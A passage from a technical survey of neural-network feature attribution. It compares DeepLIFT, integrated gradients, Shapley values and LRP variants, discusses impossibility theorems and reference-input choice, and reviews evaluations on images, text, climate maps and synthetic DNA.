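Within a single layer, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients are the same thing. Take a unit $y = \sigma(z)$ with $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. When its inputs move in a straight line from their reference values to their actual ones, so does $z$. Integrated gradients then gives input $i$ the score

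$$w_i\,\Delta x_i \int_0^1 \sigma'(z^0 + \alpha\,\Delta z)\,d\alpha = w_i\,\Delta x_i\,\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z},$$

which is the Rescale contribution. Deng and colleagues reach the same result through a Taylor expansion. Their proof needs a smooth function, so they use softplus as a stand-in for the ReLU, but the calculation above covers the ReLU too.

The equality holds across the whole network only if the hidden units also change linearly along the path, and in general they don't. In network $g$, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ stays at zero for the first third of the path and then rises to 2, so its average slope is 2/3. The final ReLU receives 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so DeepLIFT gives it a slope of 1, and the product of the two slopes is 2/3. Along the actual path, however, the second input keeps the final sum below zero until the halfway point, so the gradient with respect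 to $x_1$ is 1 for only half of the path and averages 1/2. Multiplying these averages by the change of 3 in $x_1$ gives 2 for DeepLIFT and 1.5 for integrated gradients.

The cause is that an average of products differs from a product of averages. (Sundararajan and colleagues blame the chain rule for finite differences, but the inequality they print involves only one intermediate quantity, which cancels, so the two sides are equal.)

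Deng and colleagues expect the two methods to stay close when there are few layers. Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a good approximation in most of their tests, especially on simple models, but not in recurrent networks that multiply units together. They use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to show that completeness can fail in such networks. At (3, 2) the output is 4, but using the ordinary gradient for the multiplication gives each input a score of 4, so the scores sum to 8. The product rule from the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint gives each input a score of 2, which restores the correct total.

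### DeepLIFT and Shapley values

If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and there are $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$, its average effect over all joining orders, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, absent features score zero, and the scores are consistent. Consistency means that if a feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its score in the first model is at least as high.

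Their own version, SHAP, defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values under the following assumptions:

- The reference is the average input.
- The features are independent, so the present ones carry no information about the absent ones.
- The model is linear, so its output on the average input equals its average output.

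When all of these conditions hold, both methods give $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. But a deep network is not linear, and neighbouring pixels are rarely independent. Lundberg and Lee give no bound on the error when the conditions fail.

Since DeepLIFT sums correctly without producing Shapley values, their theorem implies that it must sometimes be inconsistent. Two functions of the inputs 5 and 3 show how:

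| | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at (5, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0, 3 | 1.875, 1.125 |

The functions give the same output whichever inputs are present, so consistency requires their scores to be equal. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as DeepLIFT here, so it is also inconsistent. Its scores depend on the function's gradients along the path from the reference to the input, while Shapley values depend only on the function's outputs for the four combinations of present and absent inputs.

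Deng and colleagues describe the difference between integrated gradients and Shapley values by how each method divides a product among its inputs. For $x_1^3 x_2$ at (10, 2), with a zero reference, the output is 2,000. Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, into 1,500 and 500, while Shapley values divide it equally. Deng and colleagues consider the first division more natural for investors who put in different amounts and the second more natural for neighbouring pixels in an image. Sundararajan and colleagues also call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to produce similar scores, but these examples show that the scores can still differ greatly.

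Lundberg and Lee also proposed Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them using DeepLIFT's multipliers. Deep SHAP therefore has the same problem of multiplying averages across layers.

### The same product, grouped two ways

Implementation invariance matters most for transformers, because attention consists largely of multiplications and AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. The scores therefore depend on the order of multiplication, as You et al. show with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the first split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair, and the second gives 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

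| Method | $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's product rule | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |

With a zero reference, the 2016 DeepLIFT product rule gives the same scores as AttnLRP. A threshold of 10 would select $x_3$ in one network and $x_1$ in the other, even though the two networks always give the same output. The rule also breaks symmetry, since at (2, 2, 2) the first grouping gives scores of 2, 2 and 4 to three inputs that play identical roles.

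To test how much this matters on real data, You and colleagues built two small attention networks for handwritten digits. They left out the softmax, so that the product of queries, keys and values could be grouped either way, and gave both networks the same weights. The correlation between the two networks' maps was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1.0 for both leave-one-out and integrated gradients.

Agreement between the two networks did not lead to agreement with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one grouping and −0.07 for the other, and that of integrated gradients was −0.37. You et al. scaled each map to add up to one, which may have affected these figures because dividing by a negative total reverses every sign.

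They then compared methods on BERT, a language model with 12 layers, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. SST consists of short passages and IMDB of whole reviews. These are the average correlations with leave-one-out scores for single tokens:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention Rollout (multiplies attention weights across layers) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
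| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients, which satisfies every axiom in the list above, did worst. You et al. conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful score. However, the comparison depends on leave-one-out as the standard, which misses redundant words and gives the model text with gaps that it may never have seen in training.

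CP-LRP's lead on SST suggests that the softmax rule does more damage than the halving of products. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slope at the actual logits. If the logits are large but similar, attention looks flat and the slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. Switching off the softmax rule only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation on SST to 0.55. You et al. place the largest gains in the middle and later layers, but their IMDB results only partly support this. On IMDB, switching the rule off in the first seven to nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while switching it off in only the last two lowered it to 0.20.

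The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. In a test that removes tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than CP-LRP on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75).

### What complete scores cannot tell a user

Many users want to know how the prediction would respond if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that complete and linear scores cannot answer this in general. The journal PNAS published the work in 2024. Its premises are:

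- The method is complete, relative to one reference or to the average output over several.
- The method is linear in the sense that, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- At least some of the references lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to contain any local behaviour in question, continued by straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

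Under these premises, any local behaviour can go with any score. One feature is enough to see why. With an input of 1 and a reference of 0, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. The following models are straight lines between the listed points, and the last piece continues beyond 1:

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Effect of raising the feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Output rises | 1 |
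| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Output falls | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Output rises | −1 |

A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways. A and C are identical near the input but have opposite scores. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs by letting the other features contribute nothing.

Suppose a user sees only the score and has to decide whether the output rises or falls. A and B look the same, so the user must answer "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both. The answer is right for B with probability $p$ and for A with probability $1 - p$. In the worst case over all models, therefore,

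$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

which is what a coin toss achieves. (Sensitivity here is the rate of correct answers for one kind of model, and specificity the rate for the other.) The same argument applies to whether the model uses a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Bilodeau and colleagues name integrated gradients and SHAP as examples. The argument also applies to DeepLIFT, because summation-to-delta alone fixes the score in a network where only one input is connected to the output. The epsilon rule in ReLU networks is not complete, so the argument does not apply to it, but the rule has the same limits as gradients.

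Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem too broadly, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Several questions remain answerable. In a linear model, the scores do reveal how the output responds. The gradient detects whether a sufficiently small change in a feature matters, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it does so without error. For larger changes, the user can alter the feature and run the model again. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

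$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at about 20,000 for ten pixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for sets of models, and the Lean software has checked the proof. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. No ranking of all the features can then be both faithful to each model and the same across models.

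### Rules that lose the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) analyses the backward pass of rules that pass on only positive shares, such as the $z^+$ rule (the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$). Under these rules, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every starting vector to a multiple of the same output vector.

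Two units per layer are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. An explanation of class A starts with all relevance on the first unit, and one of class B with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
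| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the two maps are almost identical. The last layers determine the predicted class, but by this point they can change little more than the map's overall scale, which normalisation removes in most pictures. If the 0.4 were −0.4, the two directions would never merge.

Sixt and colleagues measured how fast this happens by starting the backward pass from random relevance vectors and comparing the results. They used 200 images and three networks, including the standard image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For most rules, the resulting vectors became nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These rules included the common setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, even though it allows negative shares. For such rules, the maps for the correct class and for a random class were almost the same.

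The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. The basic rule escapes because it equals gradient times input, and gradients keep their negative weights. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them mix. For inputs above their reference values, the positive stream in the layer below is

$$r^{+}_{l} = (W^{+})^{\top} r^{+}_{l+1} + (W^{-})^{\top} r^{-}_{l+1},$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed the second term, and its counterpart in the negative stream, the two streams separated and DeepLIFT converged like the others.

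Mixing rules only partly helps. With the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in its convolutional layers, the later layers could brighten or darken whole areas of the map but could not change the detail within them. On ResNet-50, even this combination converged across the whole image. This weakens the case for the similar combination used in the histopathology study in the LRP section, though the effect depends on the network.

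*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that such theories describe known failures without predicting new ones. It suggests reading these maps as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for individual inputs.

### From possible networks to a trained one

The impossibility theorem shows that misleading networks exist, but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average behaviour. For models of the form $a x^n - x$ with a randomly drawn $a$, they proved that, under a condition on the references, the sign of a complete score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

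They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to use the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, where the trained models may have been nearly linear, but no method did well on images.

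The proofs about DeepLIFT are similarly limited. They show that its scores can differ from integrated gradients and from Shapley values, but the size of the difference depends on the trained weights, so a user has to compute both sets of scores to measure it. Bilodeau and colleagues did not include DeepLIFT or LRP in their experiments. Their image tests also varied only one pixel at a time, by up to a tenth of its range, so they provide little evidence about whether a larger region with high scores matters to the network.

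## Experiments that change only the reference input

DeepLIFT leaves the choice of reference to the user, and that choice changes the scores even in a linear model, where DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$$

at the input (0, 1), where the output is 2. Each feature's score is its weight times its difference-from-reference:

| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
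|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ones (1, 1) | 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Mean (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The second feature accounts for the whole output with the zero reference but has a score of zero with the all-ones reference. The first feature has a large negative score with the all-ones reference. When the features are ranked by absolute score, the second feature comes first with the zero reference and last with the other two references.

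As the vertical-bar example showed, a feature that equals its reference always scores zero, so black pixels score zero when the reference is black, however important they are. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that integrated gradients with a black reference did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph. In their medical example, a patient's blood sugar reading of zero would be fatal, but it scores zero with an all-zero reference.

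### The candidates and the case for each

Zero is the usual default reference input, and the argument for it is that it seems to represent an absent feature. The mean input suits a user who wants to know what is unusual about a case. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) note in *Carefully choose the baseline* that the scores then highlight the features whose deviation from the average state mattered for the prediction.

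For photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives. The "maximum distance" image sets every pixel as far from its actual value as the pixel range allows, so no pixel equals its reference. But this image still contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy, an idea they take from Fong and Vedaldi, removes information in an intuitive way, but it favours fine detail because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. Uniform random noise avoids this bias, although some noise pixels will match the image by chance. Gaussian noise centred on the image is a milder version whose width the user must set.

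DNA has no obvious neutral reference input, so Shrikumar and colleagues used two substitutes. One was the background letter frequencies, which describe an average position but not a real sequence, where each position holds one whole letter. The other was shuffled copies of the original sequence. These contain the same letters, so the comparison mainly reflects the order of the letters rather than how common each one is.

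The reference input can also be a sample from the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues argue that supervised learning already assumes that training and test data come from one distribution, so that distribution can represent a pixel whose value is unknown.

Using an example of another class as the reference contrasts the two classes directly. If the input is an 8 and the reference is a 3, the scores for "8" add up to the difference between the "8" logits on the two images, and pixels with the same value in both images score zero. This choice follows from Shrikumar and colleagues' advice to ask what the user wants to measure differences against. A related proposal is to use an input on which the network is undecided between the classes.

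### Averaging over many references

A random reference can match the input by chance at some pixels, so users of noise or data samples usually average the scores over several references. DeepSHAP, as Koenen and Wright (2024) describe it in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, averages DeepLIFT scores over references from the same distribution as the training data:

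$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_i^{(j)}\,\big(x_i - x_i'^{(j)}\big),$$

where $m_i^{(j)}$ is the multiplier of feature $i$ for the $j$-th reference $x'^{(j)}$. Expected gradients does the same for integrated gradients. It averages over the references and over the points on the line from each reference to the input:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_i\big(p^{(j)}\big)\,\big(x_i - x_i'^{(j)}\big),$$

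where $g_i(p^{(j)})$ is the derivative of the output with respect to feature $i$ at $p^{(j)}$, a random point on the line from the $j$-th reference to the input. Each sample uses a new reference and one such point, so it requires only one gradient computation. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum of the scores approached its correct total more slowly than with a single reference, because the samples have to cover the references as well as the points on the line.

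Averaging the scores from several references can give a different result from using the average reference. Suppose $f(x) = x^2$, the input is 0.5, and the data contain 0 and 1 equally often. With the mean reference, 0.5, the score is 0. With the references 0 and 1, the scores are 0.25 and −0.75, which average −0.25. This average equals the model's output for the input minus its mean output on the data. The two procedures agree in a linear model. In the two-feature example, averaging the scores over the four corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives −1.5 and 1, the same as the mean reference.

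Averaging therefore makes chance matches less important, but the user still has to choose a distribution of reference inputs. A feature at its average value can still score zero, even if it has the largest weight in the model.

### Eight references on the same photographs

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of a DeepLIFT-style method. Kakati and Puhan extended the Linear and Rescale rules to VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture as a sequence and carries a memory along the scan. This required extra rules for products and normalisation. They computed scores for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with eight reference settings and compared each map with the one from a mean-colour reference. The last column gives an intersection over union labelled IoU10, which presumably compares the top 10% of pixels.

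| Reference | Mean logit difference | Rank correlation | IoU10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 8.9 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| White | 9.0 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Blur, width 5 pixels | 5.3 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Blur, width 10 pixels | 7.8 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Blur, width 20 pixels | 8.5 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| One noise image | 8.9 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.9 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

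Two random selections of 10% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.05, so the maps overlap more than they would by chance. But the maps for the black and mean-colour references, with an IoU of 0.28, share only about 44% of their selected pixels. With the lightest blur, the share falls to 22%.

The maps from the black and mean-colour references disagreed, even though the two images gave the predicted class almost the same logit on average and the scores satisfied summation-to-delta in both cases. One likely reason is that a dark grey pixel is brighter than black but darker than average, so its difference-from-reference changes sign between the two. The table compares every map with the mean-colour map, so it doesn't show how much the maps from two noise images would differ from each other.

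The reference also changed how much of the logit difference the scores assigned to the scan's memory. In a later test on 250 of the images, with a modified rule for the convolutional layers, Kakati and Puhan found that this share was 30% with noise references, 10% with mean colour and 56% with a blurred image.

### Can a deletion test pick the best reference?

Several researchers have tried to choose a reference by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the class score falls. Sturmfels and colleagues did this for integrated gradients on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. They replaced the top pixels with either the mean or blurred values. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred reference did as well as these two when the test also replaced pixels with blurred values.

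Sturmfels and colleagues then deleted a box around the centre of mass of each map. All the references performed about equally on this test, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Even a random map puts the box in a reasonable place, because its centre of mass is near the middle of the photograph, where objects tend to be. They did not name a best reference. They used 500 samples for every method, although constant references need fewer samples than distributions to converge, and they tried only one width of blur and one width of noise.

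A deletion test needs replacement values for the deleted pixels, which raises the problem of choosing a reference again. Blur did well when the test also used blur, which suggests that a test may give better scores to a reference that resembles its own replacement values. Kakati and Puhan found evidence against this. Their test always replaced pixels with the mean colour, and their score was the area between two curves, one for deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first and one for deleting the highest-ranked first, where a larger area is better.

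| Method | Mean colour | Blur, width 20 | Four noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and Rescale rules | 2.05 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| Same, with a gamma rule for convolutions ($\gamma = 0.15$) | 3.75 | 3.74 | 4.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 2.11 | 2.52 |

With the plain rules, the mean-colour reference did worst even though it matched the replacement, and noise did best in all three rows. Changing the reference raised the score of the plain rules by at most 0.7. Adding the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as a unit's change, raised it by 1.0 to 1.7 and eliminated the gap between mean colour and blur. The best reference may therefore depend on the rules.

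### Simulations with known effects

On tabular data, researchers can build the true effect of each feature into the simulation. Koenen and Wright generated outcomes from

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{12} \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and trained networks on the data. For each feature, they correlated the true effect $\beta_j\, g(X_j)$ with the scores across 1,000 test cases. They repeated each setting 200 times, and the methods included DeepLIFT with both of its rules.

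Standardising continuous inputs made zero their mean, and most methods agreed. With unscaled inputs, or inputs divided by their largest absolute value, zero references gave worse and less stable results as the effects became more complex. Using each feature's mean as the reference corrected this. Averaging over many references added little here.

However, the correlation can miss differences between references. In a linear model, changing the reference adds the same constant to a feature's score in every test case, which leaves the correlation at 1. The two-feature example would have a correlation of 1 with any of its three references, even though they rank the features differently. The mean's advantage in this test therefore comes from nonlinear effects, where the reference also changes the multipliers.

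Koenen and Wright use the same fact to explain why scoring methods often disagree. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, many methods gave scores that correlated strongly feature by feature but ranked the features of individual cases differently. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the reference, which is either chosen by the user or fixed by the method. This is plausible for their simulations, which had independent features and no interactions. In networks with strong interactions, the methods can disagree even with the same reference, as the proofs about DeepLIFT and Shapley values show.

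A second simulation tested rankings directly. Only 10 of the 20 features affected the outcome, and each method had to rank those 10 highest for each case. Over 500 repetitions, methods that used a single mean reference made noticeably more errors than methods that averaged over many references. DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable of the averaging methods. Averaging improved the rankings although it had barely improved the correlations, and ranking is closer than correlation to selecting inputs with a threshold.

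Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, found a larger effect on groups of explanations. Their method clusters cases whose scores rank the features similarly. They tested it on 2,000 cases with two features, A and B, where only A predicted the class in half of the cases and only B did in the other half. With DeepLIFT scores, both the feature importances and the groups "varied greatly" with the reference, but they give no figures for how much.

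The layout of the data may explain this result. In the first group both features lie between 0 and 2, and in the second both lie between 3 and 5. With a reference of (0, 0), every case in the second group is at least 3 away from the reference on both features, so its scores include the difference between the groups as well as the difference between the classes. On a second dataset, which describes mushrooms by categories such as odour and habitat, changing the reference only slightly changed the ranking of the top features.

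### When the same zero means something else

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, kept the reference at zero and moved the data instead. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for images with values from −1 to 0. If $m$ is the shift and $w$ and $b_1$ are the weights and bias of a first-layer unit, the copy's bias is

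$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m .$$

The new bias cancels the shift, so the two networks give the same output and the same gradient for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero reference all failed this test. Integrated gradients passed when the reference was a black image, filled with the lowest pixel value in the data.

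In the two-feature model, subtracting 1 from both features changes the input from (0, 1) to (−1, 0) and the model to $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 5$. The output is still 2. A zero reference now gives scores of −3 and 0, the same as the all-ones reference gave before the shift, because 0 in the new units is 1 in the old units. Shifting the reference as well, to (−1, −1), restores the original scores of 0 and 2.

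Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but the same reasoning applies to it. A bias cancels out of every difference-from-reference, so DeepLIFT passes their test if the reference is shifted along with the data and generally fails otherwise.

The black reference also failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, because the shift turned a digit's black background into a checkerboard while the reference was still a uniform image. Another experiment used a shift, limited to 0.3 per pixel, that was calculated to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit. Someone who controls the preprocessing can therefore control what such a map shows, unless the user checks what the reference looks like in the original units.

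Many image networks subtract the mean colour from their inputs. For these networks, the all-zero default reference in Captum and innsight is a mean-colour image, while for networks that take raw pixels it is a black image. In the VMamba experiment, the maps from those two references had a rank correlation of only 0.11.

### Does a blank input contain no information?

The usual argument for a blank reference is that it contains no evidence for any class, so the scores measure only what the actual input adds. Mamalakis and colleagues accept this for classifiers. They suggest that a single reference should be enough if the network assigns it equal probability for every class. They take this condition from Sundararajan and colleagues.

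Common blank inputs often fail that condition. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied 11 ways of replacing pixels, including zeros, means, noise and shuffled patches. With most of these, the network still predicted some class with confidence when they replaced the whole image. An image that looks empty to a person is an unusual input for a network trained on photographs, and the network still produces an output for it.

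They also measured how much each replacement lowered the logits and how far it moved the image from the training data, as represented in the network. Replacements that removed more information usually moved the image further away. They aimed to improve deletion tests, so they did not compute DeepLIFT scores with these images as references. But the finding about blanks also applies to references. If a blank reference image gives a class a logit of 6 and the photograph gives it 8, the scores for that class sum to only the difference of 2.

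Picard and colleagues propose a reference image made for each network. They adjust it until the values entering the last layer are zero, so only that layer's biases affect the logits. The resulting images look very different across networks. They were a better compromise than the standard blank images, though the biases can still favour a class.

Requiring a perfectly neutral output still does not determine the reference, because many inputs can produce that output. Suppose the neutral output of the two-feature model is 2.5, which the references (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1.25) both give. At the input (0, 1), the first reference gives scores of −1.5 and 1, and the second gives 0 and −0.5. Ibrahim and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in practice. For integrated gradients, they searched for a reference with a nearly neutral output, but their method then split the cases into groups of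 610 and 1,390 instead of two equal halves.

To make the choice unique, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, require the reference to lie on the boundary between two classes, within the range of the data, and as close as possible to the input. Their algorithm starts at the input and steps toward random examples of the class that currently has the lower predicted probability. The steps shrink as the predicted probability approaches 0.5. They tested the algorithm with integrated gradients on synthetic data, including 2,500 simulated brain images.

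With the nearest boundary point as the reference, all the scores for the predicted class were positive. More distant references gave a mixture of signs, which Morasso and colleagues regard as a fault because it makes the direction of an effect harder to interpret. In a linear model, the positive signs follow from the geometry. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so each score is proportional to the squared weight, as in the $w^2$ rule of deep Taylor decomposition. In the example, the nearest undecided input is about (0.12, 1.08), and the scores are −0.35 and −0.15, a ratio of 9 to 4. Both are negative because the input lies below the boundary, and they become positive if the user explains the lower class. The ratio would be the same for every other input, so the scores would hardly depend on the case being explained. They also could never show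 that a feature counted against the prediction. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the problem should be less severe there, but Morasso and colleagues did not test the method on real data.

### The reference as part of the question

All of these proposals treat the effect of the reference as a problem to solve. Mamalakis and colleagues reply that, at least when a network predicts a quantity, the reference states the question, and different references are useful because they ask different questions. They trained a small network on simulated maps of annual temperature, with 10,512 grid points each, to estimate the global mean temperature without natural year-to-year variation. For a map of the year 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. They explained this one estimate with four references:

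| Reference | Network's output | Scores add up to | Regions with the strongest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

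DeepSHAP and integrated gradients gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference, probably because the network was small and the task nearly linear. The differences between the rows therefore come from the reference. The first row explains why the planet is not at 0°C, and the tropics dominate because they hold so much heat. The second row explains why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter in the second row but have little influence in the first.

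The third row gives information that a zero reference would have hidden, because a zero reference leaves the difference between the two years out of the comparison. The 2025 map contained a strong pattern over the eastern tropical Pacific from the El Niño-Southern Oscillation, a natural climate fluctuation, but neither method highlighted it. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore it as natural variation.

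They therefore recommend giving all scoring methods the same reference when comparing them, since a difference caused by the references can otherwise look like a difference between the methods. Shrikumar and colleagues had done this in their DNA experiments, where they also measured gradient times input relative to the background letter frequencies. Methods with a built-in reference, such as standard LRP, need modification before they can be compared this way.

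The reply works best when the reference is a real state that someone wants to compare with, such as the climate of 1850–1880. It is weaker for the zero map, which was not in the training data. The choice of zero also depends on the temperature scale, since the same default would have meant absolute zero if the data had been in kelvin. The reply does not help much with photographs, because few users want to compare a dog with random noise. They want to know which pixels mattered, and the VMamba maps show that the answer can change substantially between references that all seem reasonable. When it does, a region that passes the threshold with only one reference is weak evidence about what the network used.

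## Tests in which the important region is known in advance

When two references give different maps of the same photograph, the maps alone do not show which one is better, so researchers also test scoring methods on inputs where they already know which region matters. Some create artificial data and plant the feature that determines the correct answer. Others use real images on which experts have outlined an object or a sign of disease.

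If only the planted feature predicts the answer, a network that predicts well must be using at least part of it. An expert's outline is weaker evidence of what the network uses, because it marks where the expert would look. A network may reach the right diagnosis from something outside the outline, and a map that correctly showed this would fail the test.

### Motifs planted in DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. They drew the letters at random and then inserted up to three copies each of the binding motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: to detect both motifs together, GATA1, and TAL1. (The paper numbers the tasks 1 to 3 when it defines them, but 0 to 2 in the results.)

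Half of the sequences with GATA1 also contain TAL1, and so do half of those without it. TAL1 therefore carries no information about GATA1, and the scores should follow this pattern:

| Task | TAL1 motifs | GATA1 motifs |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | High, and higher if GATA1 is there too | High, and higher if TAL1 is there too |
| GATA1 present | Low | High |
| TAL1 present | High | Low |

For each test sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores of the letters in each match. In sequences that contained both motifs, they counted a method as missing TAL1 if a strong TAL1 match had a total of zero or less for the first task.

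| Method | TAL1 in the task "both present" | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Sometimes missed | Scores jump at a certain match strength, then hardly distinguish stronger matches |
| Integrated gradients | Sometimes missed | |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | Sometimes missed | |
| Guided backpropagation times input | Never missed | Same jump; TAL1 also gets positive scores for the GATA1 task |
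| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel throughout | Never missed | More noise |
| DeepLIFT, both rules | Never missed | |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. It found every strong TAL1 match, but it also failed to give higher scores for the first task when both motifs were present.

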